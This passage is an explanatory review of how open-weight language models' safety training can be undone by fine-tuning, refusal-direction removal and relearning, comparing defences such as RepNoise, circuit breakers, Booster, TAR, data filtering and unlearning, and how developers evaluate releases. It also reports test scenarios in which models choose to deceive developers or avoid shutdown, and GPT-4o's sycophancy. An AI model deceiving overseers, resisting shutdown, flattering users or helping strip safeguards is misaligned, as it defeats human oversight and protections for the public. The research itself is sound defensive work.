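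RepNoise's developers reported that a Llama-2 model with their defence still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that more aggressive training could break the defence. Qi and colleagues tested it mostly within those limits. The original code had always presented the examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the order, the worst of five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat in two of the three settings tested. The attack worked more consistently when they used a standard training program instead of the developers' own.

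Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model defended with RepNoise on 100 examples, none of which contained a harmful question or answer, and the model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful requests. The new examples can't have taught it that ability, so RepNoise must have left it in the weights. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models recovered only part of their ability, even after training on harmful examples. Deleting weights may therefore remove harmful abilities more thoroughly than scrambling internal states, as RepNoise does, although the two experiments used different models and measures.

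Circuit breakers did even worse against fine-tuning. In the TAR paper's refusal tests, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time against a fine-tuned model with circuit breakers, compared with 72.5% for the same model without them. Before tampering, circuit breakers do protect models against jailbreaks, and here they barely lowered conversation quality (8.0, compared with 8.1 without them). This fits the earlier suggestion that a clear separation between harmful and harmless states could protect a paid service but not an open-weight model. But the result comes from one model and a few attacks, so it is weak evidence that circuit breakers make fine-tuning easier.

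A later variant, CRL, increases the separation. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average StrongREJECT score after harmless fine-tuning was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. After malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

### Slowing each harmful step

Vaccine and Booster, both from 2024, were designed for a different situation, in which a company fine-tunes its own model on data customers upload. An attacker controls only the data and hides harmful examples among harmless ones. The company can't inspect every example, so it strengthens the model before fine-tuning. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) describe how both methods work and try combining them.

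Vaccine starts from the idea that harmful fine-tuning breaks refusal by shifting the model's internal states. For each layer's state $h$, it computes the gradient $g$, the direction in which a small shift would most increase the loss on safe responses. It then adds a shift of fixed size $\rho$ in that direction,

$$\tilde{h} = h + \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert},$$

and trains the model to give the safe response anyway. The model learns to refuse across a whole neighbourhood of internal states, so a slight displacement should no longer switch refusal off. This answers the view that safety training adds only a small, easily bypassed control. It offers little protection, however, if an attack can bring back harmful behaviour without moving the states far, as *Safety Anchor* reported.

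Booster works on the weights. It temporarily takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction that most improves the model's harmful answers, and measures how much the step helped. Ignoring a few higher-order terms, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta - \epsilon\,\frac{g_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert}\right)\right],$$

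where $g_h$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers. The bracket is the attacker's gain from a single step. Suppose that the step lowers the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.5, a gain of 0.5, and that Booster training reduces this gain to 0.1. An attacker's first step now achieves a fifth of what it did before.

For small $\epsilon$, the bracket is roughly $\epsilon\lVert g_h\rVert$, the steepness of the harmful loss at the model's current position. Booster therefore changes an attack's initial speed, which is what Ji and colleagues plotted when they described rebound. It does not limit how steep the loss becomes a hundred steps later. This may be good enough for a fine-tuning service, because the company decides how long training lasts, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train for as long as they like.

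Akram and colleagues applied the methods to Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned it on partly harmful data. The combination produced the least harmful content, as scored by OpenAI's moderation tool (0.315), while Booster alone preserved the most refusals (five out of ten). They used only ten test prompts and ran each version once, and they present the difference as a pattern worth checking rather than a finding. The extra computing is modest. Each step of the combined training takes about four times as much computing as an ordinary step of safety training, but the company does this training only once.

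### Making a successful attack worthless

Another type of defence lets the attacker train the model to comply but is designed to make the resulting model useless. Henderson and colleagues introduced *self-destructing models* in 2023 with BERT-style language models, which predate today's chatbots. They simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the starting weights so that the attacker's loss stayed high. Tamirisa and colleagues tried the same objective on a large chat model and found that the attacker's loss stayed high only for the first few steps.

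SDD (Self-Degraded Defense, 2025) trains a model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text. Its developers expect that undoing this training through harmful fine-tuning will also damage the model's general ability, leaving it unable to follow harmful instructions. If this worked, it would directly answer West and Aydin's argument by making harmful behaviour inseparable from the model's other abilities.

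With SDD, the average harm after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Hossain and colleagues' 10% limit on lost ability should favour SDD, which is designed to make harmful models lose ability, but the search found attacks that made the defended models harmful without triggering that loss.

Even a perfect self-destruct mechanism would not stop an attacker who never fine-tunes the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that safeguards that leave harmful knowledge in the model, including TAR, are vulnerable to simpler attacks that involve no fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues on similar grounds that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance.

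A newer proposal is to change the content of a model's answers instead of protecting its refusals. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, describes decoy hardening, in which a model gives falsified answers to most hazardous requests after an attacker has removed its refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, discuss the related idea of teaching a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures, but point out that current methods generalise unreliably and can disturb related beliefs.

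Standard scores are badly suited to judging such defences. StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing an answer is, not whether it is true, so a model that gave detailed, plausible but completely wrong instructions could get the highest harm score while being of little use to an attacker. Testing these defences properly would require experts to check the answers.

### Spreading refusal out

Arditi and colleagues could switch off refusal by suppressing one direction in a model's internal states, and later work found that models have several such directions without being much safer for it. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call this a *fail-open* design, because the failure of one part lets harmful requests through. They want models to fail closed, like a door that stays locked when the power goes out. Their training method builds up backup mechanisms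 one at a time:

1. Find a direction in the internal states whose removal stops the model refusing.
2. Remove that direction, and all those from earlier rounds, while the model reads harmful prompts.
3. Train the model to refuse under these conditions, and keep its predictions for harmless prompts close to the original model's.
4. Return to the first step, for ten rounds in all.

If the columns of the matrix $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far, the removal replaces each internal state $h$ by

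$$h - QQ^{\top}h.$$

This removes the component of $h$ along those directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The model can't reuse an old mechanism, so it has to learn a new one.

On Llama 3 8B, the backups worked as intended. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions from the finished model, the share of harmful responses rose only from 0% to 1%. In a version that had lost only the latest direction in each round, it rose to 97%. The method cut the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak prompt to 1.6% across five models, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other defences. Its lead over the best of them could be due to chance. The models remained about as capable as before.

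The redundancy is incomplete, however. When Coalson and Hong searched the finished Llama model for a new direction and removed only that one, the model responded harmfully to 17% of requests. This is far below the original model's 93%, but it shows that the ten directions had not covered everything. When they supplied the first words of a harmful answer, the same model completed it harmfully in at least 83.5% of cases, while two Gemma models and a Qwen model did so in at most 5.5%. Llama had learned many ways to *begin* refusing, but its refusal was still shallow in Qi and Panda's sense.

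Coalson and Hong designed the method to resist jailbreak prompts, and their main experiments don't include harmful fine-tuning. Backup directions may not help much against it. The model learns from refusals it wrote itself, so all the directions may lead to the same few opening words. According to Huang and colleagues' theory, fine-tuning erodes refusals fastest when their openings vary little, and each step makes those words less likely, whichever internal mechanism produced them. Wei and colleagues' experiments also give reason to doubt that backup directions would help, since fine-tuning got around weights they had frozen. Fine-tuning Coalson and Hong's models on harmful examples would settle the question.

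*Extended refusal* trains the model on longer refusals, so that the signal to refuse is spread across the response rather than concentrated in a few tokens. According to Young's summary, an attack that edits the refusal direction out of the weights reduced refusals by at most 10% in models trained this way, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models. The method addresses the weakness described in the explanation based on shallow safety training. It would probably help only partly against harmful fine-tuning, as was the case with Qi and Panda's recovery examples.

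Defences against one kind of tampering often do not protect against another. In a test Young cites, attackers who edited the weights directly succeeded in 79–98% of attempts against models with defences built to withstand fine-tuning, compared with 99% against an undefended model. Young also compared five pairs of older and newer open models and found that the newer model was not always harder to strip of refusals.

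### The same attacks on every defence

Most of these results come from experiments with different attacks, models and scores, so they give little evidence about which defence is best. TamperBench tests ten defences against the same set of attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested five defended models that other researchers had released, as well as seven defences that they applied themselves to three Llama and Qwen models.

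Among the released models, TAR lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score the most, by 0.12 compared with undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against about 0.45 for the undefended model and 0.10 for guessing. About eight points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format. Even with those points restored, the TAR model keeps less than half of the undefended model's advantage over guessing. Some of the reduction in harm may therefore reflect lost ability rather than a stronger safeguard.

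The seven defences that Hossain and colleagues applied themselves did no better. TAR lowered the average harm after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD made almost no difference to either of the finished chat models. CTRL and T-Vaccine, which builds on Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to below the level of guessing, but the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harm. Such models seem unlikely to be useful to anyone, including attackers, which suggests that StrongREJECT can overrate confident answers from a badly damaged model.

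Defenders can object that these tests were unfair in two ways. Hossain and colleagues used the default settings from each defence's original paper, which may not suit a different model. Several of the defences were also designed for a weaker attacker, such as a customer who slips a few harmful examples into an upload. To address both objections, Hossain and colleagues designed a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful, and searched for the best settings for Booster and a version of TAR.

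Tuning the defences helped substantially against the weak attack in some cases. Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, which would matter to a company that runs a fine-tuning service. It reduced the Llama-3-8B base model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41, and TAR reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also usually made the defences less damaging to general ability. The researchers repeated the attacker's search against each tuned model, so these gains don't depend on the attacker failing to adapt.

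Against full-strength fine-tuning, every score was still 0.82 or higher, whether or not the defences' settings were tuned. Tuning the settings therefore doesn't make these defences adequate for open weights. The objection about threat models does hold for Booster, which is still useful for a narrower job.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers describe defences in such limited terms, and compare this to how safes are certified. A safe rated "TL-15" has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and nobody takes the rating to mean that the safe can't be opened. A developer making a comparable claim about a language model would state which kinds of modification the claim covers, how much training the defence withstands and the worst result over repeated runs.

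### How high the cost could go

Casper and colleagues reviewed the independent tests up to early 2026. Papers that introduce defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but independent testers have found resistance to several hundred training steps at best. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper gave a lower figure of a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred at best.

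The contrast is a little less stark than it looks, because one side is measured in examples and the other in training steps, and a step usually uses several examples. With 32 examples per step, 300 steps would use 9,600 examples, which is within the range claimed in the defence papers. For TAR, both figures are in steps, and the claimed figure fell from 5,000 to hundreds.

A defence that withstood several hundred fine-tuning steps would be a large relative improvement. In Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, five steps were enough to make Llama-2 give harmful responses half the time, so a defence that lasted 500 would force an attacker to take a hundred times as many. But Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the added expense would be small. They leave open whether attackers would find it harder to obtain suitable training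 data, which could matter more than the computing.

There is also a ceiling on what any defence can achieve. An attacker doesn't have to start from the protected model and can choose the cheapest model of similar ability. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all such models that the attacker can get hold of, the cost that matters is

$$\min_{M' \in \mathcal{M}} A(M').$$

If a developer publishes a base model alongside its aligned version, hardening the aligned version can't raise an attacker's cost above the cost of fine-tuning the base model. If no comparable model is available, the limit is the cost of training one from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues rely on this when they assume that an attacker won't spend a large fraction of what pretraining costs. Training a model like the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from scratch costs about $2.75 million, so better defences could in principle raise an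 attacker's cost far above tens of dollars.

It is uncertain how much of that room safety training can use. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make the process burdensome. They also suggest that methods applied after pretraining may be fundamentally limited because they may be unable to remove some kinds of knowledge deeply or put it out of reach. This is a conjecture based on a long run of failures, but Qi and colleagues' experiments give it some support. With both TAR and RepNoise, the supposedly removed ability came back after training on harmless material.

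Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to test whether the limit is real. Researchers have mostly trained defences against one narrow class of attack, and training against a wider variety might produce resistance to attacks the developer did not foresee. They could also run such training for much longer, or begin it during pretraining, before the model has fully acquired the abilities an attacker would want to restore. Support for starting earlier comes partly from experiments that filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text.

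## Whether leaving out dangerous knowledge avoids the problem

A developer can remove dangerous material from the pretraining text so that the model never learns it, instead of training the model to refuse. Researchers call this *pretraining data filtering*. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which should take much more training than getting it to reveal what it already knows.

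Under all three explanations of why safety training is fragile, filtering should last longer than safety training, but for different reasons. On the small-control view, refusal training makes an attack only slightly harder. Filtering makes an attack harder even if the model answers every request, because the model can't explain something it never learned.

Even if safety training gives attackers a direction to reverse, the effect of reversing it still depends on how probable the harmful answer was in the base model. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, reversal multiplies an answer's base probability by $(\pi_{\text{base}}/\pi_{\text{align}})^{\alpha}$, before rescaling. If safety training made an accurate harmful answer 100 times less probable and $\alpha = 0.5$, reversal would make it about ten times as probable as it was in the base model. That increase matters if the base probability was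 3%, but an answer that started at one in a billion would still have a probability of only about one in a hundred million.

Elasticity predicts that a model returns quickly only to what was in its pretraining data, so a model pretrained on filtered data has no dangerous knowledge to return to. Of the three explanations, only elasticity implies that more pretraining on other subjects should keep the model ignorant for longer.

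### Training without the dangerous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, the fullest test of this approach, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models while trying to keep out biology knowledge related to weapons. They measured that knowledge with a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves.

The filter first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 texts on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this check and stayed in. The rest went to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which identified those that were actually about the subject. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

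The stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search flagged. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. The weaker version used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 5.0%. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens in total.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, where random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on this second version, and they showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

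O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which they say is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as defences added after pretraining had withstood. The models learned some of the material but still performed well below the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text restored none of the filtered-out knowledge, although the same training quickly disabled circuit breakers. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent rather than suppressed, since encyclopedia articles about other subjects can't teach it.

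Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data did not stop models from using it when the prompt supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the models were fine-tuned and then tested with the abstracts.

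The paper argued that this weakness matters less because someone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model. O'Brien (2026) has since withdrawn that argument, because models now work as agents and greatly help even people who already have the relevant skills. O'Brien also worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" and that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. Casper said in the University of Oxford's announcement of the study that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the results, because fine-tuning did teach the models something.

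### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

*Unlearning* means trying to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. One widely used method, RMU, trains the model to move its internal states for the unwanted subject towards a random vector and keep its other states unchanged.

Fine-tuning quickly restores most unlearned knowledge. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested RMU and two other unlearning methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, and nearly all the biology knowledge returned within 200 fine-tuning steps. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still lacked much of the filtered knowledge after 10,000 steps. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama-3.1-8B model treated with RMU raised its accuracy by 27 percentage points on the subjects it was meant to forget. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had wrecked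 their general behaviour.

An attacker may not need data that contains the forgotten facts. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that training on biology text also restored forgotten knowledge about computer security, and vice versa. Biology text doesn't teach computer security, so unlearning had probably blocked access to both subjects in a similar way. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) restored forgotten answers with harmless examples that had the same sentence form but concerned different people or things. Examples on the right topic in another format did not restore them, whereas *Beyond Forgetting* found that only related text worked. The two papers disagree about how much topic matters, but both show that the knowledge had survived in the weights.

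Better unlearning methods can slow relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared two versions of a method after both models had forgotten the same amount, and the model trained with the improved version consistently regained less. This doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

### How much it costs to teach the missing knowledge

Later experiments support the finding that filtering outlasts unlearning, but the size of the advantage varies between them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing only the words and phrases left the largest model no better at predicting medical text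 than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for removing whole documents.

These figures measure how little the models knew before an attack. To measure how much training an attack needs, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each large model until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered whole documents, and reported that this had a much larger advantage over defences applied later in training.

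In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi ran a similar test in *DETER* and added a second defence. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. The table shows how much medical text, in millions of tokens, each model needed to match the unfiltered model's predictions.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
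|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the resources needed for the attack by 20, with little effect on how well the model predicted general text. It did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject that the researchers wanted to keep.

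Filtering alone looks very weak here. Fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens overcame it, whereas 305 million tokens were not enough in *Deep Ignorance*. The models and subjects differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies measured success. A model gets better at predicting medical papers as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, but it needs the facts to answer expert questions. The lower figure may therefore understate how much fine-tuning an attacker needs to get useful answers.

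The first column is also evidence against the prediction from elasticity. The largest model had about nine times as much pretraining text as the smallest, yet overcoming its filter took slightly less fine-tuning. But larger models learn faster, which could hide any extra resistance.

The opposite trend appeared in larger models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the pretraining data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all the lost performance. The computing cost of doing so rose with model size but was less than $80 even for the largest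 model.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. They calculated the price of one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, about $50, but those runs did not restore the unfiltered model's performance. The true cost must be higher, and nobody has measured it. Even training for ten times as long would cost only about $500 at the same rate, so the cost of computing is unlikely to stop a determined attacker.

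O'Brien and colleagues accept this and argue that data may be the real obstacle. The team that made the biology test and its accompanying datasets reported spending more than $200,000 on the whole project, and collecting good material for an attack might cost tens of thousands. Removing refusals would cost far less, since ten examples have been enough. But the argument holds only if the material is hard to find. Most of the protein data is public, so filtering it out creates no such obstacle.

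### Abilities that a filter can't isolate

Filtering also depends on recognising the text that teaches the unwanted ability, which is easier for specialised facts than for an ability built from ordinary skills, such as hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, removed cybersecurity data from the training of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than its predecessor.

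This was an imperfect test of pretraining filtering, because the filter was probably applied after the model had learned most of what it knew. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3 built on the same base. The model was still very capable at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that it matched a leading closed model from June 2026 on three simulated networks.

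Hacking knowledge is hard to filter out because it draws heavily on programming and debugging, which developers want their models to learn. Persuasion would probably be even harder, because people argue, advertise and plead in nearly every kind of text. Filtering is better suited to specialised biology, but a reader of O'Brien's original announcement pointed out that a capable model might work out the missing facts from general science. O'Brien now expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

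Filtering also works poorly for changing a model's *propensities*, such as its willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. A model can be willing to help with fraud without any rare technical knowledge. Developers have to rely on refusals for everything a filtered model still knows, and refusals have the weaknesses described above.

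Removing knowledge can even make those refusals less precise. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained without medical tokens was much more precise. It refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests.

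### Putting good behaviour into pretraining

If removing text does little to change a model's propensities, adding text might do more. *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. For some models, about 1% of the pretraining text was artificial documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction. Other models trained on documents about badly behaved AI, or on text with most discussion of AI removed.

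Each test question described a situation and offered the model two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Change to the pretraining text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| none | 45% | 40% |
| discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
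| badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The difference remained after the developer gave both models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unmodified model. However, the model trained on that text scored an average of four points lower on seven tests of general ability.

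The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the unmodified one. The researchers suggest that later training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model was exposed to it early on. This would fit West and Aydin's view that a model must learn what is bad to learn what is good.

The evidence on resistance to later fine-tuning is less encouraging. The effect persisted through further training on harmless data, but it did not prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. The researchers expected early tendencies to last partly because of elasticity, but any pull back towards good behaviour was evidently too weak to withstand this training. The main tests also measured a model's choices in imagined situations, not whether it would comply with harmful requests after an attack.

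Developers can add such documents late. Models trained on them only in the last 1% of base training, and then given the usual later training, chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models trained on them throughout. Filtering has to begin much earlier, before the model learns the unwanted knowledge. Repeating the pretraining of one 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 20,000 GPU-hours in these experiments. Neither method can change copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

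## What this implies for releasing open weights

A company that offers a model only through its own servers keeps some control after release. It can screen requests and answers with separate filters, inspect the data customers upload for fine-tuning, close accounts and replace a faulty model. If the company publishes the weights, it gives up all of this control, because anyone can run the model without the filters and fine-tune it in private, and nobody can recall the copies.

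Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between closed and open models with two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after people outside the company found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025 that people were later downloading more than three million times a month. Developers of open models often publish the base model as well, which gives an attacker a second model to fine-tune.

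### Decisions that depend on the paradox

If thorough safety training made a model easier to corrupt, a developer planning an open release would have to reconsider how much safety training to do and what kind. Most other release decisions depend only on the fact that safety training is easy to undo, which nobody disputes. Because of that, a developer can't rely on refusals to stop a determined attacker, and tests of the unmodified model will miss much of what it can do.

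Developers would rarely have reason to reduce safety training just because it can make later harmful fine-tuning cheaper. Qi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents removing GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. If lighter safety training had doubled that cost, an attacker would still have paid less than 40 cents, and every ordinary user would have had a less safe model.

Only one person also has to pay for the harmful fine-tuning, because others can download the result. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of open text models already circulate in versions fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. If one person spends $20 making such a version and 10,000 people download it, the cost is a fifth of a cent per download. The paradox would matter for deliberate attacks only if some defence made fine-tuning so expensive that halving the cost would let more people afford it.

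This effect may matter more for accidental harm than for deliberate attacks. Many businesses fine-tune open models on harmless data and offer them to their own customers. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a small amount of extra safety training left models more harmful after this kind of fine-tuning, while a large amount mostly did not. A developer that expects such businesses to use its model therefore has a reason to test several amounts of safety training before release, even if it isn't worried about attackers.

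### Judging a model as if its safeguards were gone

If anyone can remove a model's refusals for a few dollars, the developer should first test a copy with the refusals removed, then decide whether to release the weights based on what that copy can do. This policy works equally well under all three explanations of why safety training is fragile, because it assumes only that the safeguards will fail.

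OpenAI adopted this approach for gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

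The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then used more reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in hacking.

The biology results show why testing only the released model would have been misleading. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. However, the fine-tuned version still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

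Wallace and colleagues also compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. The two models scored about the same on average in tests by SecureBio, a non-profit.

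Training gpt-oss for hacking achieved little. The original model had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. Without hints, the original model, the trained version and o3 all failed to complete any of the simulated attacks on computer networks. An internal OpenAI advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or hacking, and OpenAI released the weights.

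The study is a much harder test than most open models have had. Its imagined attacker had a budget of millions of dollars, while the attacks in most fine-tuning research cost almost nothing. But a worst-case test can only show what the testers managed to achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small, their software tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. The test also covers only what was possible in 2025, and people will go on combining the same weights with better tools and data for years.

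OpenAI also set the danger level and decided whether its own model had reached it. SecureBio's tests provide some outside evidence about the model's capabilities, but not about where the danger level should be set.

Few other developers have published anything comparable. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the most downloaded 2025 models from ten organisations and found that only gpt-oss's included results from harmful fine-tuning done before release. Six of the ten reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, most only briefly. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release. Developers may have done such work without reporting it, but then nobody else can check it.

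### Measuring what safeguards hide

Developers could make such tests routine. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software for this purpose at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The software removes a model's safeguards in several ways and measures what changes. For each version of the model, it calculates a score for "effective dangerous capabilities",

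$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}.$$

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues also used. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. The *safety gap* is $E$ for the model without its safeguards minus $E$ for the model as released.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance with harmful requests was usually below 5% before removal and up to 95% afterwards.

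With those two compliance rates, removing the safeguards raises $E$ from 0.03 to 0.52 in the smallest model and from 0.04 to 0.81 in the largest. The two models look equally safe as released, and the larger one's much greater capability is apparent only after the safeguards are removed. Qwen2.5 models showed the same widening gap. Larger models also lost less quality when fine-tuning removed their safeguards, so an attacker would get a model that is both more knowledgeable and less damaged.

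The score is crude. A model that knew no biology could get 46% on this test by always choosing the longest answer, and with 95% compliance its $E$ would be 0.44. The smallest Llama model's 0.52 is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it is. Multiplying two separate measurements also assumes that a model answers harmful questions as accurately as harmless ones, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. How the gap changes with model size is better evidence than any single model's score.

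The safety gap measures how much harm the safeguards were preventing, without accounting for how much fine-tuning it takes to remove them. That omission often doesn't matter for a release decision, but a developer that has added a tamper-resistant defence would also need to measure the amount of fine-tuning required.

### Counting only the added risk

A model that looks dangerous in isolation may add nothing to what attackers already have. If a comparable open model is available, withholding a new one protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. On this view, a developer should compare its model with existing tools and count only the risk the model adds, called the *marginal risk*.

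Wallace and colleagues made this comparison too. On most biology tests, some other open model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. In SecureBio's tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, another open model, when both could browse the web. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the competing models for harm, so the comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added.

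Small increases in risk can add up, though. Suppose that each new open model scores two points higher on a danger test than the best one before it, and that every developer dismisses two points as negligible. After ten releases, the best open model scores 20 points higher. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

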